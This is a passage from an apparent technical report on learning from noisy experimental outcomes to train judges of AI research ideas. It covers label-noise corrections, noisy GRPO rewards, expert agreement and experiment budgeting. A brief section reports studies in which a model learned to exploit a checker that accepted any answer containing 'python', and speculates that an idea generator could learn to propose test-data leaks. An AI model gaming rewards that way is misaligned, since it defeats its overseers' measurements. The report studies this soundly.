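Label noise therefore shrinks the difference between two judges by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. With ρ at 36%, judges that are right 70% and 65% of the time agree with the labels 55.6% and 54.2% of the time, so a gap of 5 points becomes 1.4. The random error in an agreement rate over n pairs is roughly 0.5/√n with or without label noise, so detecting the smaller gap takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many pairs. The same factor applies to training, which in effect compares many possible judges on the same labels.

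The table applies this to the wrong-pick rates for one run of each idea, where σ is the noise of a single run.

| True difference | Label noise rate | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 8% | 1.4 times |
| σ | 24% | 3.7 times |
| σ/2 | 36% | 13 times |
| σ/4 | 43% | 51 times |
| 0.18σ | 45% | 100 times |

Repeating runs lowers ρ, but testing new pairs is usually a better use of the compute. When the ideas in a pair differ by σ, running each idea once gives as much information as one clean label for every 7.4 runs. Running each idea four times lowers ρ to 8%, but raises the number of runs needed to 11. When the ideas differ by σ/4, the two approaches need about the same number of runs, 102 and 105. This comparison ignores the work of coding more ideas.

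It also assumes independent labels. A hundred ideas with one run each give 4,950 pairs but only 100 independent measurements, and one lucky run can produce many wrong labels that all favor the same idea.

### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to change a training loss so that random label errors cancel on average. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) restates their formula. When errors are equally common in both directions, it is

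corrected loss = [(1 − ρ)L − ρL′] / (1 − 2ρ)

where L is the judge's loss if the recorded label is right and L′ is its loss if the opposite label is right. Averaged over the chance of a flip, the L′ terms cancel and the clean loss remains.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong pick and 0 for a right one. When ρ is 24%, the corrected loss is −0.46 if the judge agrees with the label and 1.46 if it disagrees. The gap between the two values grows from 1 to 1/(1 − 2ρ) = 1.92, and the variance grows by the square of that factor. When ρ is 45%, the two values are −4.5 and 5.5. The correction removes the bias, but training the judge still requires the extra data.

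*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that equal error rates only rescale and shift this kind of loss, so the best judge is the same with or without the correction. The correction matters more when errors mostly go one way. Suppose a laboratory compares every idea with a single baseline run whose score was too high by σ through luck. An idea that is truly better by σ then beats the recorded baseline only 50% of the time, and an idea that is worse by σ beats it 2% of the time. If the correction uses a separate error rate for each direction, the corrected loss gives a recorded win nearly three times the weight of a recorded defeat. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the method to more than two classes, such as "better", "no different" and "worse".

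A laboratory has to estimate ρ first, which it can do by running both ideas a second time. The two comparisons disagree with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), so a disagreement rate of 36% implies a ρ of about 24%. This estimate covers only errors due to chance, not faults in the code.

### Near-ties and patterned errors

Real experimental noise is in one way less harmful than this model's noise, because the label is most often wrong when the two ideas are almost equally good, and choosing the worse idea then does little harm. Suppose true effects and single-run noise are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A quarter of the labels are then wrong, but the true gap in those pairs is on average only about half as large as in the correctly labeled pairs.

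The size of the measured gap also indicates how reliable a label is, and this information is lost if a dataset records only the winner. In the same example, a label is wrong 40% of the time when the measured gap is half the noise of a single run, and 7% of the time when it is three times that noise.

The error rate of the labels can also depend on the kind of idea, which is a much more serious problem. Suppose 70% of the pairs involve simple changes, with 20% of labels wrong, and 30% involve complicated changes that the coding model often gets wrong, with 60% of labels wrong. Training a judge on more of this data would make it more confident in the wrong answers about complicated changes, even though applying the formula to the average error rate of 32% implies that 7.7 times as much data is enough. Correcting the loss with the average rate would not help, because 1 − 2ρ is negative for the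 complicated changes.

### Noise and bias in rewards

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, multiplies each attempt's reward r by u, the direction of parameter change that would make that attempt more likely. If the measurement adds an error ε, the average update is

E[(r + ε)u] = E[ru] + E[εu]

The last term is zero if the error averages zero for every idea. The updates then still point in the right direction on average, but they vary more. If the method subtracts the average reward, as is usual, it needs roughly 1/(reliability ratio) times as many attempts to get an equally precise update. For the small refinements with a ratio of 0.34, that is about three times as many.

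A constant error is harmless because u averages zero over the model's own attempts, but an error that depends on the idea can change which ideas training favors. Suppose one type of idea truly gains 0.010 and another gains 0.014, but coding faults lower the second type's measured gain by 0.006. Training will then favor the first type, and more attempts will strengthen this preference.

The reward formula can also turn harmless noise into bias. If a laboratory rewards gains and sets losses to zero, the average reward for an idea with no effect is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. The average reward is three times as large for ineffective ideas with three times the noise. Rewarding the measured gain, including negative values, avoids this bias.

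*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) extends the corrected-loss method to reinforcement learning. A matrix C gives the probability that each true reward is recorded as each possible reward, and the method uses C to calculate substitute rewards that are correct on average. Wang, Liu and Li proved that learning from these substitutes needs at most about 1/det(C)² times as many samples as learning from the true rewards. If there are two possible rewards and each flips with probability ρ, det(C) is (1 − ρ)² − ρ² = 1 − 2ρ, so the factor is the same as for labels.

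On five Atari games, the substitute rewards raised the average score of PPO, a standard algorithm, by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%. The method estimates C by comparing repeated rewards for the same situation. These are easy to collect in a game, but collecting them for an experiment means running it again.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages the attempt. Four ideas with measured gains of −0.002, −0.001, 0.001 and 0.002 get advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Four ideas with gains ten times as large get the same advantages. If single runs vary by 0.0014, the first group may contain no real differences, yet it changes the model as much as the second.

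A failed run causes the opposite problem by shrinking the gap in advantage between the best idea and the others that ran. On the small pretraining task, suppose three ideas match the baseline and get a reward of 0.3072, while a fourth gets 0.3089. The fourth idea's advantage is 1.73. If one of the other three fails to run and gets zero, the fourth's advantage drops to 0.59, barely above the 0.57 for the two that still match the baseline.

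El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, worked out the effect for rewards of 0 or 1. The key quantity is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where a false positive is a reward for a wrong answer and a false negative is no reward for a right one. With equal rates, J is 1 − 2ρ. Without the division, errors shrink the average update by exactly J. The division adds another factor, the true standard deviation over the noisy one. If both error rates are 20%, the update keeps 60% of its size when half of all attempts succeed, but only 31% when one in 20 does. Research ideas usually fail, so the second figure is probably closer to their case.

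Correcting noisy rewards beforehand doesn't help in GRPO, because GRPO then subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the noisy standard deviation with an estimate of the true one.

### How much random noise is harmless

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random errors slow GRPO down without changing its final outcome, as long as J is positive. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. The model started at 12.8% accuracy and reached 20.8% with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. With J at zero it barely improved, and with J at −0.1 its accuracy fell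 to 0.16%.

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that noisy runs would not catch up if training includes the common penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their result is compatible with that of Rad and colleagues, who left the penalty out of their experiments and found in theory that adding it makes the endpoint depend on J.

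J alone does not predict the size of the loss. In all of these experiments, J was 0.7:

| Experiment | Accuracy with correct rewards | Accuracy with errors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 20.8% | 18.6% | 2.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, competition math | 52.8% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B, school math | 74.3% | 69.4% | 4.9 |
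| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, school math | 65.7% | 59.8% | 5.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, competition math | 48.9% | 39.7% | 9.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, competition math | 52.2% | 39.5% | 12.8 |

Some of the larger losses may come from the training setup. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that El Mansouri and colleagues left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. They also note that restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points in a short test. They list the El Mansouri paper among several whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

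The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of attempts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems. When they reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 point of the score with correct rewards, though the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so the average update is still 1 − 2ρ times the correct one. When they instead reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. This second result comes from only two runs, but it is the more relevant one because seed noise in experiments also affects attempts individually.

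### Errors that repeat

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are unlike the errors in real datasets. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong math answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the rest scored 8 to 10 points below one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Training with even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. A correction method for noisy rewards did not help, although they gave it the true error rates.

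The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily produce them again and be rewarded for them. A judge could have the same problem if its labels come from an evaluation that is wrong in the same ways as the judge.

The damage is greatest when a model can learn to trigger an error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker and 0.6% with this one. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The paper concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts such outcomes. In research, the equivalent would be a change that leaks test data into training, which an idea generator could learn to propose repeatedly.

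Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the disagreement by distinguishing types of error. Random errors mainly slow learning. Other errors lower accuracy gradually if the model cannot trigger them, but may ruin training if it can, even if they are rare at first. The evidence is good for small models on mathematics and code, but narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

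### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen model had seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Other researchers credit clipping, which may reinforce what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and attributes the gains to the strength of the model, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

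Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that training with random rewards improved accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems, a gain that memorization cannot fully explain. They trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on identical answers with identical random rewards. The second version had already been trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected data. Over 16 runs using the second version's answers, the first version gained 2.9 points on average and the second gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models. Results also varied widely between runs. With the first version's answers, the second version gained only 4.5 points on average, though its best run reached 80.0% accuracy.

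A judge can improve after training on experimental outcomes without learning anything from them. A simple control is to train a second judge on the same ideas with the outcomes shuffled, using several seeds for each judge. Only the first judge's advantage over the second is evidence that it learned from the outcomes.

### From cheap rewards to costly outcomes

Training on mathematics and coding can tolerate noisy rewards partly because it uses so many of them. Rad and colleagues used about 164,000 rewards per run, and Zhu and Kang used about 610,000. Each outcome on the small pretraining task takes 3.3 GPU-hours, so 164,000 outcomes would take about 540,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory is more likely to have a few thousand outcomes.

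With so many rewards, random errors largely average out within each stage of training and mainly reduce the progress made by each update. Rad and colleagues therefore estimate that noise multiplies training time by about 1/J. When outcomes are scarce, the errors do not average out, and noise multiplies the amount of data needed by a factor closer to 1/J². With J at 0.28, which corresponds to a label noise rate of 36%, that is 13 times as much data instead of 3.6 times. A set of 3,000 independent comparisons would then be worth about 235 clean ones.

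The coding experiments with random flips also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. A recorded research outcome keeps the same error on every pass through the data, so a judge can memorize the error. The closest test of this so far is another experiment by Zhu and Kang, on 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of the human-written answers. Models trained for ten passes on the original set were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

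Finally, the models in these experiments could already solve some of the problems. Rad and colleagues' theory requires this, because reinforcement learning can only make a model do more often what it already does sometimes. The gains from random rewards suggest that some of the improvement in mathematics comes from drawing out existing skills, and a poor signal may be enough for that. A judge meant to learn something experts do not know, such as which new optimizers will keep their advantage in larger models, may have no such skill to draw out.

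## Calculating how many outcomes improve on an expert's estimate

Both an expert's estimate and a measured result can differ from an idea's true effect. Comparing their errors shows how many runs it takes to match the expert's accuracy. A longer version of the same calculation applies to a judge that has to predict the effects of untried ideas.

### One idea

If the expert's error has a standard deviation of v and a single run has a noise of σ, the average of n runs matches the expert's accuracy when σ²/n = v². The expert is therefore worth

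σ²/v²

runs. In the earlier example of small refinements, σ is 0.0014, true effects have a standard deviation of 0.001, and the expert accounts for half of their variance. That makes v 0.00071, so the expert is worth about four runs. This assumes a precise baseline. If the baseline gets only as many runs as the idea, it takes about eight runs of each to match the expert.

About half of that value requires no expertise. Guessing that every refinement does nothing gives an error of 0.001 and is as informative as about two runs, because the typical effect is smaller than the noise. The expert's knowledge of the particular idea accounts for the other two runs.

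A measured result can add to what the expert knows even if it is no more accurate than the expert's estimate. To combine the two, a researcher should weight the result by its reliability ratio for what the expert doesn't know, which is 0.20 for one run in this example. Combining one run with the expert's estimate lowers the error slightly, from 0.00071 to 0.00063.

When effects are large compared with the noise, even one run is far better than a forecast. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of small experiments and measured how much repeated runs of the starting recipes varied. The table shows how informative its forecasts were when it had no earlier results. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors and subtracts the noise of the runs from the forecast errors.

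| Task | Forecast error (v) | Noise of one run (σ) | Forecast's worth in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model | 0.036 bits per byte | 0.0054 | 0.02 |
| Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model in mathematics | 1.9 points | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Speeding up a model's output | 16.5 tokens per second | 0.56 | 0.001 |

The mathematics figure is the most dependable because its noise estimate comes from 21 repeated runs, while the other two estimates come from three and four runs. All three forecasts were about the result of the small experiment itself, so scale mismatch does not affect them.

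### When no number of runs is enough

If a proxy run also has a systematic error of size b, the average of n runs has a squared error of b² + σ²/n. It matches the expert when

n = σ²/(v² − b²)

which has no solution if b is as large as v. With the same σ and v as before:

| Systematic error (b) | Runs needed to match the expert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.0004 | 6 |
| 0.0006 | 14 |
| 0.0007 | 196 |
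| 0.0008 | no number is enough |

Wen and colleagues, for example, measured optimizer speedups that fell from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew. An expert who guessed 1.2 times for the larger model would have been off by 0.1, while even a thousand runs of the smaller model would have given an answer off by 0.3.

Only the unpredictable part of the mismatch counts toward b, because if every gain shrank by the same known factor, a researcher could correct for it. Repeating runs also stops being worthwhile well before the limit. After σ²/b² runs, the random error equals the systematic error, and removing all remaining randomness would lower the total error by only 29%.

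Biased runs can still be useful alongside the expert's estimate. If the two errors are unrelated and b equals v, combining the expert's estimate with very many runs gives an error 29% smaller than the expert's alone. But the researcher has to know roughly how large b is and give the runs' result less weight to account for it. The errors may also be related, since experts form many of their opinions by watching small experiments.

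### Many ideas tested once, or fewer tested repeatedly

To predict untested ideas, a judge needs general rules, such as how much a certain type of change usually helps. Let s now stand for the variation between ideas that the judge cannot explain. If a laboratory tests m ideas of one type with n runs each, its estimate of the average effect has a variance of

(s² + σ²/n)/m

For a fixed total of N = mn runs, this equals (s²n + σ²)/N, which is smallest when n is 1. With s at 0.0006 and 100 runs in total, testing 100 ideas once each gives an error of 0.00015, testing 25 ideas four times each gives 0.00018, and testing ten ideas ten times each gives 0.00024.

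Repetition makes more sense when each new idea takes a lot of work to set up. If setting up an idea costs k and each run costs c, a budget B covers B/(k + cn) ideas. Multiplying the variance by B gives

(s² + σ²/n)(k + cn) = s²k + σ²c + s²cn + σ²k/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n = (σ/s)√(k/c)

At $3 per GPU-hour, an outcome in Si and colleagues' pretraining task costs about $10. If a programmer's time costs $1,000 per idea, the best number of runs per idea is (0.0014/0.0006) × √100, or about 23. Running each idea only once would take 4.3 times the budget for the same accuracy, while anything from 10 to 50 runs would take at most about 12% more. If a coding model can write the program for $1, the formula gives 0.7, so one run is enough.

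Testing many ideas also averages out systematic errors that vary independently from idea to idea, which is another reason to prefer breadth. It doesn't remove errors shared by a whole type of idea, such as when the speedups all shrink in larger models.

### When a judge overtakes the expert

A judge that predicts the effect of a new idea has three sources of error: the variation s that it cannot explain, the uncertainty in the rules it has learned, and any shared systematic error, β. If the judge starts with no opinions and has p separate rules to learn, m outcomes leave an uncertainty in its predictions of roughly p(s² + σ²)/m. Its total squared error falls below the expert's v² when

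m > p(s² + σ²)/(v² − s² − β²)

In this calculation, errors in coding or scale that are specific to one idea add to σ². The table uses the same σ and v as before and assumes 20 rules to learn and no shared error.

| Variation the judge cannot explain (s) | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | about 180 |
| 0.0006 | about 330 |
| 0.0007 | about 4,900 |
| 0.0008 | no number is enough |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many rules research judgment consists of. The required number of outcomes is proportional to p, so 200 rules would take ten times as many. A language model would probably need fewer, since it has already been trained on much of what researchers have written. The table does show that a small change in how finely the judge can distinguish ideas can raise the number from hundreds to thousands, or make any number insufficient. A shared error of 0.0003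 would raise the second figure from 330 to about 930.

A judge given only a category such as "new optimizer" may therefore never estimate as well as an expert who reads the code. More detailed descriptions of each idea could help more than additional outcomes, but they may also give the judge more rules to learn.

### How much experts agree

The expert's error v is hard to measure directly, but disagreement between experts gives some idea of its size. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected researchers' opinions of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. The procedure had three stages:

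1. Four researchers per question separately scored its three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence.
2. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs.

This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The table shows how often researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with the recorded preferences.

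| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It appeared to help only when researchers were confident, where agreement rose from 59% to 68%, or about one standard error. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so discussion may have an effect that averaging does not, but this comparison used only 44 preferences.

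The 77% probably overestimates human performance somewhat. Baig and colleagues chose their filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Without the four most frequent proposals, agreement was about 70%. But the estimate usually compares scores from two different researchers, which adds noise. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

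Agreement can be converted into a rough measure of knowledge. If each score is the proposal's quality plus the researcher's own error, and both follow bell curves, two researchers whose scores have a correlation of r agree on a share

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of pairs. An agreement of 53% gives an r of about 0.09, so quality accounts for only 9% of the variance in one researcher's scores. Such a researcher would pick the better proposal about 60% of the time. If experts knew as little about small training refinements, one expert would be worth 2.2 runs, only 0.2 more than guessing that every refinement does nothing. It would take the average of about ten such experts to account for half of the variance, as the earlier examples assumed.

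Researchers' confidence seems to reflect easier pairs rather than better judgment. If the other researchers were right only 60% of the time on those pairs, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 60% of the time. Unless the 68% agreement is partly luck, the others must also have done better than usual on these pairs. Expert estimates may therefore be quite good for a minority of ideas and nearly useless for the rest, in which case outcomes would add the most information where experts are unsure.

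The recorded discussions also suggest what outcomes could settle. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Experiments could resolve these directly.
- In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. An experimental result would not settle this.
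- In 32%, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one did not know the earlier work. More time would probably have helped, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

None of this shows how often the researchers were right, because nobody ran the proposed experiments. Experts can all agree and be wrong, or predict the same result but disagree about a proposal's value. TASTE is evidence that one researcher's quick opinion is a noisy label, but it measures v only indirectly.

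### How many test pairs a comparison needs

Baig and colleagues also tested 19 language models on the 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the average was 52%. If all 19 had guessed independently at random, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, which is some evidence that it did more than guess. It also scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals.

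A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that the researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. The author agreed that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The author also argued that a model with a large reasoning budget should not need a simulated conversation.

With so few pairs, only large differences are detectable. To distinguish accuracies of p₁ and p₂ with a conventional test on separate samples, each sample needs about

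7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

pairs, where 7.85 is the square of the 2.80 standard errors used earlier. If the judge and the expert answer the same pairs, the number is 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ², where δ is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of pairs on which exactly one of them is right.

| Expert's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Pairs for each, separate samples | Shared pairs, if d is 30% |
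|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 9,300 | 5,900 |
| 60% | 64% | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 70% | 350 | 230 |
| 60% | 77% | 110 | 74 |

These figures assume correct labels and independent pairs. If each label comes from one run of each idea and 24% are wrong, the 4-point difference shrinks to about 2 points and takes roughly 8,900 pairs per sample to detect. Reusing ideas in several pairs, as TASTE does, also makes the pairs less informative.

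Testing a judge can therefore take more experiments than training it. A test with 1,500 independent pairs needs 3,000 outcomes, while training the judge to match the expert took 330 in the earlier example. A small company could train a useful judge and still have too few outcomes to show that it beats an experienced researcher by 4 points.

### What outcomes cost

Computing time per outcome varies by a factor of nearly 10,000 across published projects. The figures below are averages, and the GPUs are not all of the same type.

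| Project | GPU-hours per outcome | Outcomes from 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists, five-minute pretraining runs | 0.08 | 120,000 |
| Prime Intellect, optimizer runs | 1.4 | 7,100 |
| Si and colleagues, small pretraining task | 3.3 | 3,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, output-speed experiments | 16 | 625 |
| Wang and colleagues, all nine tasks | 65 | 154 |
| Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning for coding | 407 | 25 |
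| DataDecide, models of all sizes | 780 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues used 171,862 H100-hours to produce 2,653 records, an average of about 65 hours each. At that rate, the 330 outcomes in the earlier example would take about 21,000 H100-hours, and 4,900 outcomes would take about 320,000. The median task cost about $127 per experiment.

The number of outcomes can also overstate how much a project can learn from them. On their pretraining task, Si and colleagues tested about 8,700 proposals over 68 training steps, using about 29,000 GPU-hours. The proposals became increasingly repetitive, and by the end, 119 of the 128 in a step were versions of the same two ideas.

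Even 320,000 GPU-hours would be a small expense for the largest laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

Neither figure shows how much computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* likewise reports that final training runs were a small share of research computing at three companies. Spending somewhat overstates how much computation experiments use, because GPUs sit idle more often between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs.

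At $3 per GPU-hour, 1% of Anthropic's spending in that quarter, or $100 million, would pay for about half a million outcomes at Wang and colleagues' average cost. A large laboratory could therefore afford enough small experiments to reduce random error to almost nothing. Measuring the systematic error at full scale is much more expensive. One run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed and cost about $210 million, so the same $100 million would cover less than half of it.

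## Decision theory for choosing costly experiments

A laboratory that can afford many small experiments still has to decide which ones to run. In decision theory, the value of an experiment is the average improvement in the decisions that follow it. Even a precise experiment is therefore useless if the laboratory would do the same thing whatever the result.

### The value of one run

The decision theorist Ronald Howard set out this idea, the value of information, in 1966. The calculation has three steps:

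1. Find the expected payoff of the best choice with present knowledge.
2. Find the expected payoff of the best choice after each possible result, and average these according to how likely each result is.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The answer is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result. The experiment is worth running if the answer exceeds its cost.

Suppose a laboratory must adopt or reject an idea. Rejecting it pays 0, and adopting it pays its true effect. An expert's best guess is m, with an uncertainty of standard deviation v, and one run has a noise of σ. The result will move the estimate up or down from m. Nobody knows beforehand where it will end up, but the possible new estimates follow a bell curve around m with standard deviation

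τ = v² / √(v² + σ²)

The laboratory will adopt the idea if the new estimate is above zero, so the run is worth

τ × [φ(z) − zΦ(−z)], with z = |m|/τ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−z) is the probability of a value below −z.

With v and σ both equal to 1, τ is 0.71. If the expert is undecided (m = 0), the run is worth 0.28. If the expert expects a loss of 1, the same run is worth only 0.025. The measured gain must then exceed 1 to justify adoption. That happens 8% of the time, and the updated estimate averages 0.32 when it does. The run is also worth 0.025 if the expert expects a gain of 1, because it might prevent a mistaken adoption.

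If one unit of value stands for a 1% saving on the $210 million training run in the earlier example, the two runs are worth about $590,000 and $53,000. An outcome on a small pretraining task costs about $10, so almost any such experiment would pay for itself if its result carried over to the large model. The choice is difficult because the result may not carry over.

The value of several runs can also grow much faster than their number. If the noise is 3 and the expert expects a loss of 1, one run is worth 0.00007, because a single result is almost never strong enough to reverse the decision. Nine runs are worth 0.025, about 370 times as much, so a laboratory that valued runs one at a time might never do the first one.

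### Rules for dividing a budget

Ideally, a laboratory would plan its whole sequence of experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) writes the lowest expected cost of settling a set of hypotheses H as

V(H) = min over e of [c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) × V(H after o)]

where c(e) is the cost of experiment e and the sum covers its possible outcomes o. With ten possible experiments and two outcomes each, planning five steps ahead already involves 3.2 million sequences. Finding the best plan is intractable in general, so practical rules approximate it.

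The knowledge gradient looks one run ahead. For each idea, it applies the formula above with |m| replaced by the gap between that idea's estimate and the best of the others. The laboratory runs the idea with the highest value, updates the estimate and repeats. Here is an example with a noise of 1:

| Idea | Estimate | Uncertainty | Value of one more run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | under 0.0001 |
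| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.19 |
| C | −1.0 | 1 | 0.0005 |

The next run should go to B, although A has the higher estimate. The simple formula requires independent results and a known noise level that is the same for every idea, according to *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020), which covers methods for finding the best of several noisy options. Later versions let a result for one idea change the estimates of similar ones. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that the rule is optimal when only one measurement remains and is certain to find the best option as the budget grows without limit. With budgets between these extremes, it can overlook ideas that need several runs before the evidence could change which idea is chosen.

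Optimal computing budget allocation instead tries to maximize the probability of picking the best idea. If idea i is a distance dᵢ behind the leader and has noise σᵢ, the runs for any two ideas behind the leader should be in the ratio

nᵢ / nⱼ = (σᵢ/dᵢ)² / (σⱼ/dⱼ)²

The leader, with noise σ_b, gets σ_b√(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²) runs, where the sum covers the other ideas, and nᵢ and σᵢ are the number of runs and the noise for idea i. For example, if three ideas have equal noise and two of them trail the leader by 1 and 2 points, then out of 100 runs the leader gets 45, the idea 1 point behind gets 44, and the idea 2 points behind gets 11.

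The derivation assumes that the true effects and noise levels are known. In practice, the procedure estimates them from at least five initial runs of each idea, which is a lot for a laboratory with hundreds of proposals, and it doesn't use what experts already know. The procedure also treats all wrong choices as equally bad. An idea 0.1 behind the leader gets 100 times as many runs as one that is 1 behind, even though choosing it by mistake would lose only a tenth as much. Hong and colleagues describe variants that minimize the expected loss instead.

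### Choosing the size of a run

Both rules assume that every run costs the same. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization chooses an idea and a fidelity together. Hyperband follows a fixed schedule of run lengths, whereas this method decides again after every result:

1. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts each design's score at each fidelity and the uncertainty of the prediction.
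2. Calculate how useful each combination of design and fidelity would be.
3. Divide by the cost and run the combination with the highest ratio.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat.

*A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes several measures of an experiment's usefulness. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a design would beat the best one so far, counting shortfalls as zero. One version multiplies this by the correlation between the cheap and full evaluations. Max-value entropy search favors runs that reduce uncertainty about the best achievable score. *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (2024) left another measure, the multi-fidelity knowledge gradient, out of its comparison because it took too much computing. That computing matters less when each experiment takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

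The best fidelity depends on what the expert believes. Suppose the expert's uncertainty is 1, a full run costs 100 and has no error, and a proxy run costs 1 and has an error of 3, all from scale mismatch.

| Expert's estimate | Proxy run: value per unit of cost | Full run: value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.126 | 0.0040 |
| Loss of 1 | 0.00007 | 0.0008 |

The proxy is about 30 times better value for the undecided expert, but the full run is about 12 times better value for the pessimistic expert, because the proxy has almost no chance of changing the pessimist's decision. Repeating the proxy would not help, since the mismatch is the same every time.

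The method therefore depends on knowing how proxy and full-scale results are related, which requires testing some ideas at both scales. If its model treated the mismatch as independent noise in each run, the method would keep running proxy experiments as though repetition would average the mismatch away. The standard formulation also assumes that cost depends only on fidelity, as *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024) points out. This is often untrue of research ideas, since some are much harder to code than others and some slow down every training step.

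### Finding the best idea or teaching a judge

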